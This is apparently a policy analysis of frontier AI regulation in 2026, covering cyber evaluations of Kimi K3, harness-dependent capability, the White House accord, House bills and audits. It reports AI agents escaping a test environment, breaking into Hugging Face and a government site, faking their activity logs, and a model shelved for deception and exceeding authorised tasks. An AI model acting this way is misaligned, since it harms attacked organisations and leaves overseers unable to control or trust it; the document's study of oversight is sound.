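The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The other test, the simulated company network The Last Ones, had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

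| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fully exploited on ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone gave it initial access and directed it to do so.

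A model that succeeds once in ten attempts still poses a risk if an attacker can afford ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far. On a real network, however, nine failed attempts might alert the victim.

The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests the two bodies could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The table therefore overstates K3's disadvantage to an ordinary criminal, who can use the stronger American models only with those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

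### What a lag of six months means for a 30-day delay

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 16 estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking ability the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

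UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their own systems before models with similar abilities become available without safeguards. A government review under the June executive order can last up to 30 days, which could take up about a seventh of the lag reported by Epoch AI, and it doesn't necessarily give trusted partners more time.

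Suppose a closed model is ready on January 1 and an open-weight model of equal ability will appear in mid-July. If the government keeps the closed model to itself until January 31, partners who could have started work on January 1 lose a month of preparation. They lose no time if the open-weight developer learns by copying the closed model's answers, because that developer also has to wait for the release. In both cases, the delay prevents misuse of the closed model for a month and gives officials time to repair their own systems. But most of the preparation time comes after the review, and the order includes little guidance on how anyone should use that time.

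Finding a flaw early also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In a report of October 29, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can use a fix to locate the flaw. Getting updates to users faster might therefore do more good than a longer review.

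The White House framework of August excludes open-weight models altogether, so even an American company that publishes its weights faces no 30-day review.

### The argument about system builders

A model needs other software to attack anything. This software, often called a harness or scaffold, gives the model tools, stores what it has learned and checks its work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that offensive ability is a property of the model, the harness and the test protocol together. It calls rules that restrict only the model "necessary but not sufficient".

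Their main experiment used a model more than 2,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. They built a harness around it with hand-written tools for spotting suspicious code and confirming flaws, then tested it on a program in which they had planted nine weaknesses. The complete system found all nine. Without the hand-written tools, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and it identified the right line of code for only two. A tester who reported only the first result would have credited the model with results that depended on the tools.

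Another experiment tested how well evaluators measure jailbreaks. The researchers made 225 automated attempts to get harmful help from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude as successes, but a researcher who read those answers found no usable harmful content. The judge had often mislabeled Claude's neatly structured refusals as help. The researcher's review also lowered GPT-4o's rate from 60.9% to 45.8%. Only one person read the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but three automated graders using a published rubric also rated GPT-4o more harmful than Claude.

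The export controls of June followed a disputed jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable. Riegler and colleagues point out that the finding was about a model, a prompt and a task in combination, and that there was no agreed way to measure how much ability the jailbreak added. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result under similar conditions.

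Riegler and colleagues propose that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it. In their experiments, that is the builder of the harness. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and they argue that none of these roles clearly fits the builder.

But the choice of model plainly matters. On the same simulated network, The Last Ones, three groups of models averaged very different numbers of steps (11, 17 and 28.5). The small model found planted flaws using tools that performed most of the task, which is weak evidence that a harness could make it rival Mythos on real software. Regulators can also supervise a dozen developers more easily than thousands of people writing harnesses. Many of those people are defenders, such as Mozilla's engineers, who would follow a new rule while criminals ignored it.

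The reply is weaker when a capable open-weight model has a good harness. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, which improves harnesses automatically. On one public benchmark, the same model passed between 20% and 80% of the tasks, depending on its harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. Once a model's weights are public, the company that builds or runs the attack tool may be the only one a regulator can act against.

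Limiting the duty to companies that sell or operate automated hacking tools would spare volunteers most of the burden. The company would test the complete product and check who was buying it. The EU's code of practice already covers part of this by requiring testers to use at least as much skill as the attackers they expect, which should mean testing the model with a good harness. But the code puts this duty on the model's developer, who may never see the harness a customer builds later.

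### China and other states with binding rules

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so China's government is in the best position to require tests before the weights are released. Its interim measures on generative AI, binding since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The assessment mainly covers the content a service shows its users, including politically forbidden content. The measures do not require developers to test whether their models can write exploits, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

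Holding back weights would also conflict with China's diplomacy. On July 17, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Models that those countries can download and run themselves are an attractive offer.

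South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the European approach. Developers of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare for safety incidents. The act doesn't prescribe a hacking test. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

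More countries are writing laws. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that Vietnam has designated official categories of high-risk AI systems and that Australia expects to legislate in 2027.

### Britain's voluntary system and the cyber bill

In contrast to China, Britain has strong testing capacity but no law that lets its testers demand a model. UK AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and runs some of the most demanding public hacking tests. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

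The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several, such as the lack of mandatory incident reporting and weak controls on internal use and containment, correspond to the problems of the summer. Others include the lack of any power to halt a model and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee's recommendations include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

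UK ministers have wavered between voluntary testing and legislation. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). By September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

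In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on October 12, Narayan (2026) said Britain had been working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that UK AISI was now testing the newest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The wording suggests that access had been in doubt, and that the US government had some say in whether a British body could test an American model. Narayan also announced work on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm.

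The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, quotes his promise to "legislate wherever necessary" and his advice to companies not to release a model if they can't adequately control its risks. New rules were most likely to come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water and was then in the House of Lords. Narayan said the government was considering how to identify and report near misses. Such reporting would cover some events that California's law leaves out.

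Within days, the government proposed a new clause for the bill. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The power would apply through the supply chain, so the developer of a model used by an energy company, for example, could count as a critical supplier. On that reading, the clause would probably not cover an unreleased prototype unless an essential service depended on it, so it might not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

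On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is compatible with the clause, because a power over suppliers of essential services is narrower than a duty to test every frontier model. But a company that dislikes British inspections might hold back its products in response to either the power or the duty.

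Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that partly supports Reynolds's fear. Companies released 7% of models later in Britain than in the United States, or withheld them from Britain altogether, and the equivalent figure for the EU was 11%. The four-point difference may partly reflect the EU's binding duties for frontier models, which Britain lacks, but it may also reflect other European laws, such as those on privacy. The British figure shows that delays happen even without a law on frontier testing.

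### Models that another government can switch off

The June export controls had already shown that a country can lose access to frontier models without passing any law. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, companies and public bodies in allied countries lost them without warning or a contractual remedy. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but the country that produces a model can withdraw it within days, even from an ally.

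Most governments cannot build a national alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. They consider the danger more a future one than a present one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as missing updates and default passwords. Fixing those failings helps protect an organisation whether or not it has Mythos.

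For the longer term, they recommend negotiating guaranteed access, running models on domestic computers, pooling resources with neighbouring countries and training specialists. Guaranteed access would help against a company's sudden commercial decision, but less against a government that invokes national security, as the US did in June. Domestic computers provide independence only if the country also holds the model's weights, and American companies rarely share the weights of their best models.

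Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also recommend keeping open-weight models as a hedge. A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 can go on using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which is also why criminals can keep using it. But the model will be months behind the best closed ones, and relying on a Chinese model for national defence is politically awkward for an American ally. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the hedge more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

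Britain hopes to make progress through international agreement. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island", and that AI would be a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety to accompany the presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a convention could in principle cover Moonshot and Z.ai before they publish their next weights. No British law could do this reliably.

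## September to December 2026: the White House accord, outside audits and bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, two pages of voluntary promises about frontier models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. His June 2 executive order dealt with how well a model can hack, and the accord also covers models that hack without being told to. Two House bills and a draft written by Anthropic would legally require outside checks on developers.

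### Four layers of control

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
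- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer includes the promise about hacking, under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This fits the summer's incidents better than California's SB 53 does, because it sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. It also applies during training, so it covers models that a company never plans to release. But no developer can yet guarantee such a result, and the accord leaves "unintended" open to argument in cases such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went through a form that anyone may use.

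The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and the accord is one of its few public commitments to outside checks.

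Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agent had broken into an Australian government site, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the measures into law.

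### The deadlines of December 3

The September text had no dates. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met with the six companies and they agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, based on a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
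| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for the board's independent committee to have met and checked whether the company is keeping its promises |

The accord sets no penalty for missing these dates. The last item is only an aim, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards the auditors would check.

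Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. If a company told its customers that it had an outside auditor when it didn't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the statement as deceptive. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force, so he helps supervise a voluntary scheme whose members include two companies his agency is investigating. In California, a company that copied the promises into its published safety framework would risk a penalty under SB 53 if it broke them.

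The controls due in January should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted such controls after the summer, so an auditor could help most by checking whether they work.

### What an audit would have had to examine in July

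An auditor who read OpenAI's policies in June 2026 and confirmed that its test environment existed could easily have approved both. The failures that led to the Hugging Face intrusion were in the network, the response to alerts and the training tasks.

The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. An auditor would have needed access to the research network, and the skill to attack it, to find that route. The auditor would also have needed to see how staff responded to warnings, because OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert and restarted its hacking tests in July. Checking that monitoring was switched on would not have revealed either decision. It would be more useful for an auditor to ask who may stop a test and whether anyone has ever done so.

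OpenAI had also rewarded some models in training for stealing answers. An auditor could have found this only by examining the training tasks and the behaviour they rewarded, which companies consider among their most valuable secrets.

The agents faked parts of their activity logs, so an auditor would have to compare those logs with network records that the agents couldn't alter. Checking a random sample of runs would probably miss any break-ins. Anthropic found its first three by searching 141,006 test runs. If six of those runs contained a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about 4% of the time. An auditor therefore needs to search every run, probably with the company's own tools.

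The first attempt on OpenAI's internal service came on May 8, about nine weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A yearly audit could have missed that whole period.

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. That would help if senior managers didn't know what was happening in the laboratory, but less if they knew and wanted the tests finished quickly, since the four layers don't include a report to the government or the public. They also don't guarantee the auditor any particular access.

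OpenAI set limits on the review by METR and Redwood Research, and the reviewers agreed to leave out subjects such as the company's safeguards and security failures. Access matters because an audit meant to prevent a repeat would have to start with those subjects.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

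The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and each account could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send. OpenAI has good reason to control some information, since details of a hacking model's safeguards would help an attacker. But auditors learn a lot from employees, who will say less if they can't tell which answers might get them fired. Written rules agreed with the evaluator before work starts would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

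SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers would not clearly cover such conversations, because METR is a private organisation.

### Two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Four other members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as the draft is titled, also covers subjects such as fraud, education and employment.

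Obernolte's second text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals only with frontier models. It is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so he probably drafted most of it before he knew about the case. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
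|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same model threshold; most duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers and their models |
| Who checks | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | An outside auditor every year; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
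| Internal use | Covered by the company's framework and by audits | Covered by risk summaries every three months and, for the largest developers, by verifiers | Government could block use as well as release |
| Reports | Developer reports incidents within 15 days | Developer reports incidents within 72 hours | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Power to block a model | None for officials | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge |
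| State laws | Overrides laws on developing models, for three years | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Overrides some laws on disclosure and incident reports |
| Status | Discussion draft | Bill text, with number and committee still blank | Circulated privately |

Both House texts use California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage). The FRONTIER Act also counts help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. This addition is useful because it would probably cover an attack that a criminal directs step by step, which SB 53's wording on cyberattacks seems to leave out.

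Under both texts, a licensed verifier judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one at which the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Neither text names a hacking test or sets a pass mark. Verifiers would have the very difficult job of estimating how much good a model will do as well as how much harm, and a sufficiently profitable or useful model might pass despite a serious danger.

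The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise the computation threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a future dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Incident reports under the House bills

Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act has the injury requirement that kept California's law from covering the July intrusion. Under both, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so is the theft of model weights. The June draft also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could include every successful jailbreak if read literally. The FRONTIER Act omits this category.

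The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. OpenAI's responders learned on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, the Act would have required a report by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under the June draft's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Neither text defines loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the models because it could switch them off.

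These reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who ask for them. If a model breaks into an organisation's systems, neither bill requires the developer to tell that organisation, so Services Australia could still have waited twelve weeks to be notified by email.

Penalties in both texts can reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A report filed a month late could therefore bring penalties of up to $30 million. SB 53 has the same limit per violation but no daily rule.

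### Terms for auditors

The FRONTIER Act sets much stricter auditing terms than the accord. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and officials could order an extra assessment after an incident. These requirements cover internal use. If such a law had been in force in October, OpenAI would have been legally required to talk to a licensed verifier, though it could still have set reasonable confidentiality rules.

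Smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, and a vague framework would be easy to comply with. The developers could also bar the auditor from taking notes or removing documents.

In every version, the developer chooses and pays its checker. The FRONTIER Act forbids tying payment for the yearly audit to its result and requires licensed verifiers to be independent of the industry. An auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Congress could avoid this by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and collect the fees.

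Both House texts also shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would accept the work. But with this much protection, a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

The June draft includes strong protection for whistleblowers, with double back pay for people whose employers punish them unlawfully. This protection covers disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not disclosures to a private evaluator. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

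### The power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem. It could then ask for a hearing inside the department. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings.

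Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. It could not recall copies of an open-weight model from private computers.

The procedure addresses several complaints about the June ban on Anthropic's models. The secretary would have to explain the danger, state what would end the order, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order. However, a court could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar ban under this bill could begin and end before any judge considered it.

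The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another letter like June's, which cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Officials could argue that this was a different reason for restricting a model.

### Anthropic's draft

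Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A federal judge would make the decision, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

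In June, Anthropic had asked for more, including mandatory independent tests and government power to block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. Its framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bills. It also covered a fourth kind of risk, from AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic told reporters that the October draft represents the June framework, but the draft does not include this fourth risk among its grounds for blocking a model.

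*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The comparison with today has some merit, because Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply in June, while under the draft officials would first have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. But today's power rests on a doubtful reading of export law, and judges can issue emergency orders within hours. A judge would also give companies some protection against a ban meant to punish them. The imminence requirement is harder to defend, because testing before release is meant to find dangers while there is still time to fix them.

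Anthropic has an obvious interest here, as the only American developer to have had its models banned. After the criticism, it said it would revise the draft and called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

No Senate bill on frontier testing is known to have advanced. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing one in the autumn, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026). That account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet. If the account is right, Anthropic, which has asked Congress for regulation, had enough influence to delay the bill. The Hawley and Murphy bill on liability for hacking agents would apply after an attack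 and would not require tests.

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but considers it harmful overall as written, because it would displace so much state law.

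The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules is narrower in that it would cover only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. But those are the main subjects of the state laws, and this ban would not expire after three years. It applies to laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and lawyers would probably argue over whether SB 53's existing duties count as new. California's planned emergency shutdown orders seem to fall outside all three subjects, so the state might keep that part of its November proposals but lose independent testing.

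State consumer-protection and computer-crime laws would survive because they apply to everyone. California's attorney general could therefore still sue OpenAI over the summer's break-ins.

Both texts would ban state rules before the federal duties begin. The ban would start when the president signed the bill, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and officials would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. For up to six months, a developer might have no working duty to report an incident to either a state or the federal government. Congress could fix this by delaying the ban until the federal duties take effect.

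A good argument for one national rule is that developers release the same model in every state, and filing a separate report in each one would not make the model safer. Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is closer to that standard than Anthropic's draft, mainly because it requires verifiers to be licensed and gives officials direct power to act.

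### Where state and foreign rules agree

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the promises companies made in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, its paper, finds that they converge on four measures for developers: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing their models for dangerous abilities and taking steps to reduce the risks.

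This agreement should make a federal law easier to write, but leading companies had already promised most of it in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI already had a published framework when its agents entered Hugging Face. The rules differ more on questions that mattered in July, such as how serious a harm must be and whether outsiders must check the company's work. Illinois requires an outside check. New York's legislators included one but later dropped it, and California's added one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

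The study also concludes that the power to shut down a model had lost support, because none of the newer state bills included it. Its analysis ended in June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act proposed such a power in July and California's officials did so in November.

### Models that companies held back

While Congress debated who should be able to stop a model, OpenAI shelved one of its own, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

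On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This is one of the few limits on internal use any company has announced.

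These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are better evidence of caution than signing an accord. They may have little effect outside the company that makes them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, because other developers would continue their work.

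Each company also set its own standard and decided when its model had met it. No government is known to have ordered either delay. The FRONTIER Act might not have changed OpenAI's position, because a model's tendency to exceed its authorised tasks is a reason to hold it back long before anyone can show an imminent catastrophic risk.
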